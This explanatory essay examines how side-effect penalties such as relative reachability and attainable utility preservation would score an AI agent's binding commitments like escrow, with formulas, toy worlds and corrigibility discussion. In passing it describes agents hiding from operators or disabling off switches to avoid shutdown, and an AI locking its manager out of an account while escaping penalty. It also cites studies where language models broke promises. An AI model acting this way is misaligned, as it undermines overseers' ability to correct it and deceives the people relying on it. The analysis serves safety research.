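# Would side-effect penalties count an AI's binding commitment as high-impact?

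## What binding commitments are and how side-effect penalties work

A side-effect penalty, or impact measure, is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or what can still be achieved in it, more than its task requires. Researchers proposed such penalties because nobody can list in advance everything that an agent ought to leave alone. A binding commitment is a step by which an agent removes some of its own later choices, or makes them less attractive, so that others can rely on what it will do. Signing a lease and paying a deposit are everyday examples. A commitment works by closing off possibilities, so it can conflict with the best-known side-effect penalties, which penalize agents for doing that.

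Suppose an AI that buys parts for a manufacturer finds a supplier who can make an unusual valve at a good price. The supplier would first have to retool a production line, and that money would be wasted if the order fell through. So the supplier will start only if the AI gives up the power to back out, by making the order final and sending the payment where neither the AI nor the manufacturer can recover it. The manufacturer won't get the valve unless the AI agrees, but if it does, a manager who finds out next week that the valve's thread is wrong can do nothing about it. Should a side-effect penalty make the AI treat this commitment as a high-impact act, and would the penalties researchers have proposed do so?

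Almost nobody has written about this question directly. But the proposed penalties have exact definitions, so one can apply them to small cases and check the results.

### Giving up options on purpose

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) explained how having fewer options can leave someone better off, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, a price of $16,001 would cost them $21,001 in total. That is more than the house is worth to them, so they would walk away, and the seller can either take the $16,000 or lose the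 sale.

The house buyer profits at the seller's expense, while in the valve order the supplier asks for the commitment and both sides gain from it. In both cases, someone who had a reason to go back on a deal no longer has one, or no longer can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, distinguishes making a commitment from making it credible. An actor commits by binding itself to a course of action, so that reneging is impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through.

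Either can occur without the other. As Schelling points out, a buyer who makes the bet and tells nobody has given up flexibility for nothing. Someone can also trust a promise with nothing behind it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies how AI agents come to make such promises in conversation, such as telling a customer that a colleague will call back when the agent has no way to make any colleague do so. The promise may win the customer's trust, but it removes none of the agent's own options.

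The obvious way for an AI to make a commitment binding is to use money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a study of the technical systems that AI agents will need, lists escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only if enough other people pledge too). The paper describes software as likely to be more useful in the short term, especially smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when certain conditions hold. One agent writes and deploys the program, and the other can read it to check what it will do. But the program can act only on facts it receives through a reliable digital connection, which usually excludes physical details such as the thread on a valve.

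An AI might also point to its own code as evidence that it will keep a commitment. Early work on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems could read one another's source code and act on what they found. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that this will be easy with systems produced by large-scale training, which may be about as opaque as human brains. A counterpart who can see every number inside a neural network may still be unable to predict what it will do.

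An agent can also commit itself by handing over control, either to a device that does what was promised and is simple enough for outsiders to understand, or to a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. In one of Schelling's examples, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent wins the negotiation because the board is out of reach. Leskelä notes that automated devices cope badly with unforeseen events, and that a clever agent may have arranged a way around the device before showing it to anyone. Contracts can be circumvented too. The seller in Schelling's story could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, so the bet is binding only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

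### The conflict with correction

The board of directors that cannot meet is an uncomfortable example for people who want AI to stay correctable. An AI's principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that is entitled to correct it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept that correction, including shutdown. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates that paper's requirements as five conditions. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not stop people from pressing it, and does not try to get it pressed. Any subagents that it builds (separate machines or programs that it sets to work) must also respect shutdown. Otherwise, the agent does its job. The 2015 paper also showed how difficult it is to define a utility function that meets these conditions,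 according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a more recent attempt at the problem.

The purchasing AI violates none of the five conditions. It will shut down as soon as the manager asks, and it has neither touched the button nor built a subagent. The money is still gone, because the conditions cover only the agent and its switch, and the manager has lost the power to reverse something the agent arranged. The broader term "override" covers a principal's power to stop the AI, change its instructions, or reverse what it has set in motion. A binding commitment can remove the third power while leaving the first two intact.

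Binding commitments can conflict with human control even when contracts are well drafted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to machines. Its extreme case is Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system that the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, the system would leave little chance to call off the launch. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a commitment that a human can override. If the commitment consists of a change to the agent's weights that makes it take some action, the user can shut the agent down, and the counterpart does not get the promised action. The same paper mentions an agent that misunderstands its user and commits the user's funds to a project the user does not support.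 In that case, the user would want an override to work.

An AI's commitments can also serve its principal. An AI that has credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives is more useful to nearly everybody. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives this as an example of a commitment that people can't offer, because they can't forget at will. A good penalty would therefore have to distinguish between commitments. Penalizing all of them would stop the valve order and the privacy guarantee along with the Dead Hand.

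### Putting a price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, start from a pair of household examples. An agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Another agent has to make an omelette. Both will break something irreversibly if left to themselves, but only the omelette requires it. A flat rule against irreversible changes would save the vase and forbid the omelette. So Krakovna and colleagues use a price instead of a rule. At each time step the agent receives

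total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that results, b is a baseline state with which to compare it, and d measures how far s′ deviates from b. The number β sets how much the deviation matters. Walking around the vase costs a few seconds, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile, whereas the reward for the omelette is large enough to pay for the eggs.

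A penalty of this kind doesn't forbid any action, including making a commitment. If closing a deal earns 50 and causes a one-time deviation of 0.5, an agent with no other costs will close it when β is below 100 and do nothing when β is above 100. Calling a commitment high-impact in this setting means that d is large for it. Whether the agent still makes the commitment depends on β and the size of the reward.

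Someone has to choose β, and this would be harder in practice than in the experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty in every environment and kept the one that performed best on a measure of what the designers wanted, which the agent never saw. Their results show what a penalty can do with a well-chosen β, but not how to choose one without that measure. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, considers starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful, and if the people lowering the penalty can tell when they have lowered it too far.

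### Relative reachability

The formula leaves d open. An obvious candidate is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. For this one needs a measure of reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y when it follows policy π, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at exactly 1 there is no discounting, and R is just the highest probability of ever getting there. The simplest penalty, unreachability, is then 1 − R(s; b): zero if the agent is at the baseline, one if there is no way back.

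The Box environment shows a flaw in the unreachability penalty. Box is a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and loses 1 per move, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still reach the other side and push it back. The longer route is preferable, but even that push can't be undone exactly, because after pushing the box back the agent is on the wrong side of it. Since neither route allows a return to the original state, both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent has no reason to take the longer one. It took the shortest route with every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried. Similarly, an agent that has broken one vase out of a hundred gets no additional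 penalty for breaking the rest.

Relative reachability (RR) repairs this by asking about all states, and not only about the baseline:

RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in S, the set of possible states, and |S| is the number of states in that set. For each x, the loss is the reachability from the baseline minus the reachability from the agent's current state, or zero if x has not become less reachable. The penalty is the average of these losses. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, whereas pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable, and the agents with the RR penalty took the longer route.

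RR measures magnitude somewhat differently from the everyday sense. Suppose there are n vases, each either whole or broken, giving 2ⁿ states, and a robot can break vases but not mend them. Without discounting, breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, for an RR of 0.5. Breaking a second raises RR to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to 0.999. More breakage increases the penalty, as intended, but the first vase adds more than all later ones combined. The same arithmetic applies to any irreversible yes-or-no fact that is independent of everything else, such as whether a contract has been signed. If both answers were open before, settling the fact makes half of the states unreachable, whether a dollar or a factory is at stake. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps using weights learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than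 others. The penalty for a commitment would depend a good deal on those weights.

### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) base the penalty on goals instead of states. They worry that by the time designers correct a mistaken reward function, the agent may already have done something that makes the correction useless, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment. They want the agent to remain able to pursue the right goal. Since nobody knows that goal yet, they have the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary.

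For each auxiliary goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the attainable utility: the most (discounted) reward for that goal that the agent could expect if it took action a now and afterwards did nothing but pursue that goal. The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares the action with a no-op, which means doing nothing for one time step:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

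R is the task reward, and λ has the same role as β. Scale corrects for the arbitrary size of the numbers in a reward function. In the experiments, Scale is the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op), which is the agent's total ability to serve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step. Designers can instead set Scale to the penalty for some mild reference action.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 after a no-op, and is considering an action after which the utilities would be 10, 4 and 13. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 30, so with λ at 0.67 (the paper's default) the agent loses about 0.2 of reward. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal square ends the episode, so the agent can earn no auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty then equals the scale, and the reward for success is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward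 is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

Turner and colleagues drew thirty reward functions at random, with no information in them about crates or people. Surprisingly, the agent still avoided getting a crate stuck in a corner and bumping into a pacing human. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. They explain that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, so preserving the ability to pursue a few goals also preserves the ability to pursue many others, quite possibly including the correct one. The evidence comes from very small worlds, where these abilities are perhaps more closely linked than elsewhere.

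AUP is essentially RR when it has one auxiliary goal per state, satisfied by reaching that state, and penalizes only losses. Krakovna and colleagues put both into one family, in which the penalty is a weighted sum of differences in some kind of value between the baseline and the current state. The two methods differ in the kind of value they compare and in how they treat the sign of the difference.

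### Compared with what?

Every penalty so far compares the agent's situation with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. The natural first choice is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on.

The Sushi environment shows how a starting-state baseline can lead an agent to interfere. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and the route that knocks the dish off the belt is no longer than the route that leaves it alone. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, which counts as a loss relative to the starting state. To prevent that loss, the agent knocks the dish off the belt. On a scale where 0 stands for this interference and 1 for the desired behavior, agents with RR or AUP penalties and a starting-state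 baseline scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it lacked the reason to interfere that the penalty creates. By the same logic, a purchasing AI with this baseline would hesitate over its own irrevocable contracts and would also have a reason to stop a colleague from signing one.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that state too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop them, and every penalty with this baseline did nearly as well as possible in the Sushi environment. But the agent is penalized for as long as its world differs from the one in which it never acted, which can give it a reason to undo what it has just done, even something good like rescuing a vase.

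To avoid that, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the next comparison starts from the world as it then stands. This baseline therefore penalizes a commitment only at signing. By the next day, the signed contract is part of the background, and so is anything the supplier has begun to do because of it.

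A comparison only one step ahead can miss delayed effects, however. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it two steps later. Right after the action, little seems to be lost, because the vase is whole and the agent could still take it off. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes a vase on the belt, so it would have broken there too and the agent is never penalized. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

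Contracts can also have delayed effects. Suppose the valve order comes with a three-day right to cancel. The AI gives up almost nothing on the day it signs, and on the fourth day the right lapses whether the AI acts or not. The stepwise baseline gives almost no penalty for this loss on any of those days unless it includes a rollout that forecasts past the deadline. Turner and colleagues let their planning agents forecast up to time step 9 and compare the attainable utilities there. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a comparison at a single time step misses whatever happens after it, so they sum over all later steps, with less weight on the distant ones.

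Doing nothing can cause harm, although all of this assumes that it is harmless or at least unremarkable. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent driving a car on a winding road takes no action (a no-op), the car crashes. If the penalty is measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty.

### Losses, gains and two kinds of commitment

Standard RR penalizes only decreases in reachability. AUP penalizes increases as well as decreases because it takes the absolute value of each change. In the example with the values 10, 4 and 13, a decrease-only version would penalize only the drop of 6, and an increase-only version would penalize only the rise of 3.

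Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable, which they admit looks odd at first. They do this because people must remain able to give the agent the right goal, and the agent must remain able to pursue it. If an agent expects to be shut down when it does nothing, it can attain more by hiding from its operators. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage this, and experiments in which an agent can disable its own off switch support the concern. According to Krakovna and colleagues, however, penalizing gains as well can interfere with desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does.

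A commitment usually brings both a loss and a gain. When the purchasing AI signs, it loses whatever else it could have done with the money, and it gains a supplier who will now make the valve. Neither penalty subtracts the gain from the loss. RR cuts each state's difference off at zero before adding, so a gain on one state never reduces the penalty for a loss on another. In AUP, the gain increases the penalty. The commitment's benefits can therefore count in its favor only through the task reward.

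Turner came close to this subject in early writing on AUP, which describes every action as a "commitment" to some part of the space of outcomes. Compared with doing nothing, some commitments narrow the set of outcomes the agent can still attain, because they use up time or resources or rule out an option. Others widen it, because they bring the agent money, knowledge or something else useful for almost any goal. Turner also proved, for a version of the penalty that covers every computable goal, that an agent cannot change how well it can serve its own goal without changing how well it could serve some other goal.

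This is a much broader use of the word than Schelling's. Walking to the left is a commitment in Turner's sense, even if nobody knows about it or relies on it. Binding commitments also fit Turner's scheme, because the agent narrows its options in order to widen them through somebody else's trust. AUP penalizes both the narrowing and the widening but has no term for the trust that connects them.

### Whose options?

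R(x; y) describes where the agent can get to, and Q_i(s, a) describes how much reward the agent could collect. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they measure the difference between two worlds by what one particular party, the agent, could attain in each. The manufacturer enters both formulas only as part of the agent's environment.

Designers deliberately use the agent's own ability as a workable stand-in for what they would like to preserve, people's ability to get what they want, because the latter is hard to write down. This is sensible in the setting that Turner and colleagues describe, where the designers get things done through the agent. They give it a reward function, look at what it does, correct the reward function, and have it try again. If the agent can still do whatever they may ask next, they can still get it.

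A separate term can account for the principal's power. Nayebi uses a variant of AUP as one part of a corrigible agent, but protects the off switch with another term, which takes priority over the AUP term and measures whether a human's order to shut down would take effect. RR and AUP as first published contain no such term, and a commitment can easily affect the agent's options and the principal's differently. Suppose the purchasing AI transfers its right to cancel the valve order to the manager. Both penalties increase because the AI has lost an option, although the manufacturer can still cancel. Suppose instead that the AI keeps the right to cancel and locks the manager out of the account. As long as the manager was not about to step in, the AI can still reach and attain everything it could before, so the penalty is close to zero.

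## Locking money in escrow

Escrow is probably the simplest binding commitment an AI can make. The buyer gives the payment to a third party, or to a program, which passes it to the seller once the job is complete. Escrow would let the valve supplier retool without worrying that the order would fall through. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues discuss escrow, but we can use their definitions to calculate the penalty an agent would receive for using it, and a world with five states is enough to show the main results.

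### What the lock costs

A buyer's AI starts in state H, holding some money. It can spend all of it on one of two purchases, which lead to states A and B. Or it can lock the money in escrow, which leads to L. A seller then does a large job, and when the AI accepts delivery, it moves to D. The AI can't reverse any of these steps. From H it can reach all five states, counting H itself. From L it can reach only L and D, and once it is in A, B or D, it can't leave.

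This calculation uses RR without discounting and with the stepwise inaction baseline. If the AI had done nothing instead of locking the money, it would still be in H and could reach all five states. From L it can no longer reach H, A or B, so the RR penalty is 3/5. Accepting delivery makes L unreachable too, which adds 1/5. The total penalty is 4/5, the same as for buying A immediately, since that purchase makes every state except A unreachable.

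For AUP, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, which give a reward of 1 for reaching A, B and D. After a no-op the AI can still attain any of them, so the scale is 3. Locking the money reduces the attainable reward for A and B to 0 and leaves it at 1 for D. The penalty is therefore 2, and after scaling the AI loses 2λ/3. Buying A also makes two of the three goals unattainable, so it gets the same penalty.

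| Step | RR, as a multiple of β | AUP, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the money (H to L) | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Accept delivery (L to D) | 1/5 | 0 |
| Buy A at once (H to A) | 4/5 | 2/3 |

By this measure, a lock is no more drastic than an ordinary final purchase. If the deal is worth 1 in task reward, the RR agent refuses it when β is above 1.25, and the AUP agent refuses it when λ is above 1.5. At Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.45, so the AUP agent goes ahead. The λ threshold is higher here than in their gridworlds, where it is 1, because one auxiliary goal is still attainable after the lock.

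Unlike in a purchase, most of the penalty falls when the agent locks the money, while the reward comes only after the seller has done the job. Suppose the job takes 30 steps and the agent values a reward 1 percent less for every step it has to wait. A deal worth 1 at delivery is then worth 0.74 when the agent locks the money, and the β at which the agent refuses drops from 1.25 to 0.99. For AUP, the limit on λ drops from 1.5 to 1.11. If the whole penalty fell at delivery, the delay would reduce the reward and the penalty equally, and the limit would not change. So an agent with β at 1.1 would buy something worth 1 from a shelf but refuse to order something worth 1 that a seller still has to make, even though it would accept the same order if payment and penalty both came at the end.

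The penalty depends on how the money is released and which baseline is used. In the five-state world, the AI has to accept delivery. If the program instead releases the money automatically when the seller finishes, the last step happens whether or not the AI acts, so a stepwise comparison doesn't penalize it. An inaction rollout would forecast that step and apply most of the missing 1/5 at the moment of locking. With the inaction baseline, the agent would be penalized 3/5 of β again at every step while the money stayed locked, so a slow seller would make the total penalty much larger.

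The AUP result also depends on which auxiliary goals are chosen. With only A and B as goals, the penalty would be all of λ for locking and half of λ for buying A. With only D, locking would carry no penalty. Turner and colleagues drew their goals at random. In a version with a great many random goals and a very patient agent, each goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent heads for the best state it can reach and stays there. On average, the best of five such values is 5/6, the best of two is 2/3, and a single value is 1/2. The penalty is therefore 1/5 of λ for locking and 2/5 for buying A. Accepting delivery adds 1/4, partly because the scale has shrunk along with the agent's options. Locking alone is penalized half as much as buying A, but locking and accepting delivery together are penalized slightly more than buying A.

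### The chance to commit already counts as an option

The lock gets no credit for making D possible, even though the seller does the job only because the money is locked. D was already reachable while the AI held the money, because the AI could lock the money and wait for the job.

This holds well beyond the example. Any state an agent can reach after committing, it could also reach beforehand by committing first, so committing makes no state more reachable and may make some less so. The same is true of attainable utility, since any utility the agent could attain from L it could also attain from H by going through L. As long as the option to commit stays open, committing can lower either measure but not raise it. Decrease-only and two-sided AUP therefore give the same penalty, and an increase-only penalty is zero for every such commitment.

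Discounting changes this slightly. With γ at 0.99, D's reachability is 0.98 from H and 0.99 from L, which is one step closer. RR ignores the gain of 0.01, while two-sided AUP adds it to the penalty. The argument fails for an offer that lapses if the agent waits, because doing nothing then loses D too.

These penalties protect an agent's power to bind itself, as one of its options. An agent that carelessly closed its only escrow account would lose access to L and D, and RR would penalize it for losing both. But Schelling's buyer profits from that power only by using it, and the penalties also penalize an agent for using it.

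The penalty is the same whether or not the manager asked for the deal, because the request appears in neither R nor Q. It can only raise the task reward, which must then outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette. This works fairly well for locks, because an AI gains nothing by locking money for no reason. But if a faulty reward function gives 1 for a deal the manager would have forbidden, no value of β will block that deal while allowing an identical one the manager ordered.

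### Locks that open again

Escrow arrangements often have an expiry date. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family whose AI hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. A secure program holds 300 euros of the family's money. It pays the agency when the agency's AI supplies a proof, which the program can check, that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. The family cannot veto the payment at that point. The family gets its money back if the consulate refuses the visa or the job isn't completed within 30 days.

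Suppose the lock in the five-state world expires after 30 steps and returns the AI to H. Without discounting, the lock incurs no penalty, because the AI can wait and then reach every state it could reach before. The same would be true of a lock lasting 30,000 steps, which most buyers would consider harmful. Discounting makes the penalty depend on the length of the delay. With γ at 0.99, a delay of 30 steps multiplies the reachability of a state by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so H, A and B each become about a quarter less reachable. Averaged over the five states, RR is 0.16, compared with 0.60 for a permanent lock. With the three goals from the table, the AUP penalty falls from 0.67λ to about 0.18λ.

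The penalty for a temporary lock depends on how long a step is. If a step is a day, the family's 30-day lock reduces the reachability of each affected state by a quarter. If a step is an hour, the same lock lasts 720 steps and removes nearly all of that reachability, as a permanent lock would. Anyone who shortens an agent's steps has to adjust γ to match, or refundable locks will start to be penalized as if they were irreversible.

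The zero for an undiscounted lock also assumes that the AI can wait for the refund, for example by declining delivery. The family's AI can't do that, because the agency can finish the job and collect the money. The AI can return to H only if the agency fails. Say that happens one time in ten. Then H, A and B each keep a reachability of 0.1 from L, while D loses nothing, since the AI can lock the money again after a refund. RR comes to 0.54. With an agency that fails half the time, RR is only 0.30, so the penalty awkwardly favors the agency that is less likely to deliver.

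Contracts also differ in when the buyer loses the right to withdraw. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The buyer can reject a job until it pays the budget into escrow. After that, only an evaluator can reject the job or mark it complete, though the buyer can be refunded once the deadline has passed. A buyer with an RR penalty could therefore agree to any number of jobs without being penalized, and the penalty would begin when it funded one. This seems right, because the seller has nothing to rely on until the job is funded.

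### What refusing would cost

If β or λ is high enough, the agent refuses all such deals. How much it gives up by refusing depends on whether anything else can replace a binding contract.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the alternatives using five language models from 2024 and 2025, one of which played both with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximize its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leaves all the players worse off than if they had cooperated. With contracts, every player drafted a scheme of payments based on the players' moves, the players voted on the drafts, and the winning scheme took effect if they accepted it. With mediation, players could let a third party move for them, knowing its full plan in advance. In other versions, the same players met repeatedly, or players met changing partners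 and could see how those partners had behaved.

On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism. Contracts raised the average to 0.80, mediation to 0.70 and repetition to 0.59. Reputation raised it much less, to 0.32 when players saw only their partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

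An agent that could not enter contracts or use mediators would thus give up most of the gains from dealing with strangers. With a regular partner it would lose perhaps a quarter of the gains, and possibly less in the long run. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the score with repeated interaction rose to 0.99, about the same as with contracts. A manufacturer that orders from the same supplier every month may not need its AI to lock any money in escrow.

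The contracts in these games aren't quite escrow, since they attach payments to moves and all players have to accept them. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player binding itself alone would not help, because the other would still gain by defecting. In a purchase, the buyer's commitment alone can be enough. Tewolde and colleagues give a small example in which one player can earn 0 by producing a benefit of 10 for another, or earn 1 by doing something else. Without a commitment, the first player chooses the 1 and the benefit is lost. If the other player commits to paying 5 for the benefit, both end up with 5. The valve order is nearly the same, and locking the payment in escrow would be enough to secure it.

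The models also had trouble drafting good contracts in some games. Their proposals made cooperation the safest choice 94 percent of the time in a public goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a common pool. In a game about entrusting money to a partner, most models managed this only 50 to 67 percent of the time. An earlier workshop paper, *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that language models used commitment devices well in simple games but less well in a game about harvesting a resource that changes over time.

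An AI that isn't allowed to lock money in escrow could still promise to pay. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models keep promises that nothing enforces. They told each of nine models which move it had publicly announced in a one-off game and what the other players had announced, then let it choose in private. They used six games with three to five players each. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, with rates from 29 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke the promise 73 percent of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38 percent of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. Most models seldom acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

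The overall rate doesn't predict how often an AI would break its word to a supplier, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements themselves and tested every possible combination, including ones that sensible players would never have announced. They also told the models to maximize their own payoff. They think models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, though a model might take a promise more seriously if it had reasons for making it. Still, a bare announcement did little to restrain models told to maximize their own payoff, and a supplier with a production line at stake would be unwise to rely on one.

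### What a fixed contract leaves out

Enforcement also has limits. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that cannot distinguish between situations calling for different actions. Its theorem applies when, in some of those situations, no outcome that is best for the group is also stable among self-interested agents. Every contract written in the same terms then falls short of the best joint result, whatever fines or bonuses it contains. The proof depends almost entirely on this condition, so it matters how often real contracts meet it.

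Their experiments give one plausible case. Language models negotiated a contract, and a program enforced it. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt (a game in which cooperation is worthwhile only if both players attempt it), with an added choice between high and low effort that the program could not detect. Models told to be selfish cooperated 82 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 percent in the stag hunt. But they held back effort, and fell 60 and 68 points short of the maximum joint efficiency score of 100. In versions without the hidden effort choice, the shortfall was 16 points. Models told to maximize the group's total scored close to 100 with no contract.

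Checking the thread on the valve is hidden effort of this kind. If a program releases the money when a parcel arrives, a supplier who knows this has little reason to check the thread. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system and note that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. For matters of judgment, such as whether a hotel suits the family, they let the parties appoint an AI model with a fixed prompt, and both sides must accept its verdict even if it misjudges the hotel.

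Huang and colleagues also found that agents rarely renegotiated inefficient contracts. In a repeated fishing game with a predictable fish stock, the models could have written an ideal harvesting rule, but they set the limits too low and renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was demonstrably inefficient. Compared with having no contract, enforced contracts reduced the total catch and unenforced agreements increased it.

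These results give a principal some reason to want a charge on locking, even for deals it has requested. After the lock, the AI can no longer respond to anything the contract doesn't cover. The loss of H, A and B measures this only very roughly. Suppose the example had a sixth state, in which the seller delivers a valve with the wrong thread and collects the money. The AI can reach this state from L, and also from H by locking first, so the new state adds no loss. But the average is now over six states, so the charge for locking falls from 3/5 to 1/2 even though the seller can now cheat.

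Weights on the states would remove this effect if they gave the bad delivery zero weight. The penalty would still be the same for a contract that releases the money for any parcel and one that releases it only after an inspection, unless a failed inspection returned the money. A refund keeps H, A and B partly reachable and lowers the penalty, so RR does favor contracts with an inspection and a refund. It favors them because the agent has a way back to those states, regardless of the valve's quality.

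### Escrow as a way to stay correctable

Some people have proposed escrow because it seems to leave the AI under control. The idea comes up in the discussion of *April 15, 2040*, a short story posted on an online AI safety forum. In the story, a tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, so it offers taxpayers an agreement. Those who sign give up fraud, and the authority forgives their past offenses. The deal takes effect if 90 percent of each tax bracket signs. A taxpayer can sign only if their AI assistant commits never to break the agreement, even if the taxpayer orders it to.

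One commenter objects that an AI would have to give up its corrigibility to make such an agreement, which suggests that corrigibility and AI-powered cooperation are incompatible. A reply suggests two ways around this. One is to "put resources in a dumb incorrigible box that releases them under certain conditions". The other is to let the AI make only very short-lived commitments, during a single action such as a purchase.

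Escrow keeps most of the principal's override intact, since the manager loses only the power to recover the money in escrow, and everyone knows the maximum loss in advance. The assistant in the story, by contrast, accepts a limit on which orders it will obey. If the AI writes and deploys the escrow program itself, that program is arguably a subagent, and the conditions for corrigibility that Nayebi restates require subagents to respect shutdown. Using an existing escrow service avoids this problem.

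The tax agreement shows a limit of the escrow proposal. A simple device can hold a deposit, but it would have to recognize fraud to release the money correctly, and the tax authority proposed the agreement because it couldn't recognize fraud itself. Conditions like that require either an outside enforcer with some judgment or a commitment inside the AI. The suggestion about short-lived commitments helps here because the taxpayer in the story has to attach a signed copy of this year's return to the agreement. Once the honest return is filed, most of this year's promise has been kept, and the AI's future obedience matters much less.

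The commenter then asked whether such devices would be enough to keep corrigible AIs competitive. *CoopEval* is fairly encouraging about deals with checkable terms, since its contracts worked through payments and left the models free to choose any move. The hidden-effort experiments are discouraging about deals whose quality a program cannot check.

Escrow does not affect the off-switch, but neither penalty takes this into account. If a designer told an AI to commit only through escrow, to keep it corrigible, and then added an RR penalty with β at 1.3, the agent would refuse every permanent lock worth 1. Restricting it to quick purchases would not help, because buying A outright incurs the same penalty of 4/5.

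Another reply in the thread proposes keeping the AI corrigible but requiring all the human parties to an agreement to consent to any override. In the five-state world, this opens a path from L back to H whenever the supplier agrees. If the AI could obtain that agreement one time in five, the undiscounted penalty for locking would fall from 0.60 to 0.48. The manufacturer could then correct a mistake, but only with the supplier's consent. A supplier who has cut the wrong thread into a batch of valves has good reason to refuse or to ask a high price.

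## Throwing away the steering wheel, and threats that are never carried out

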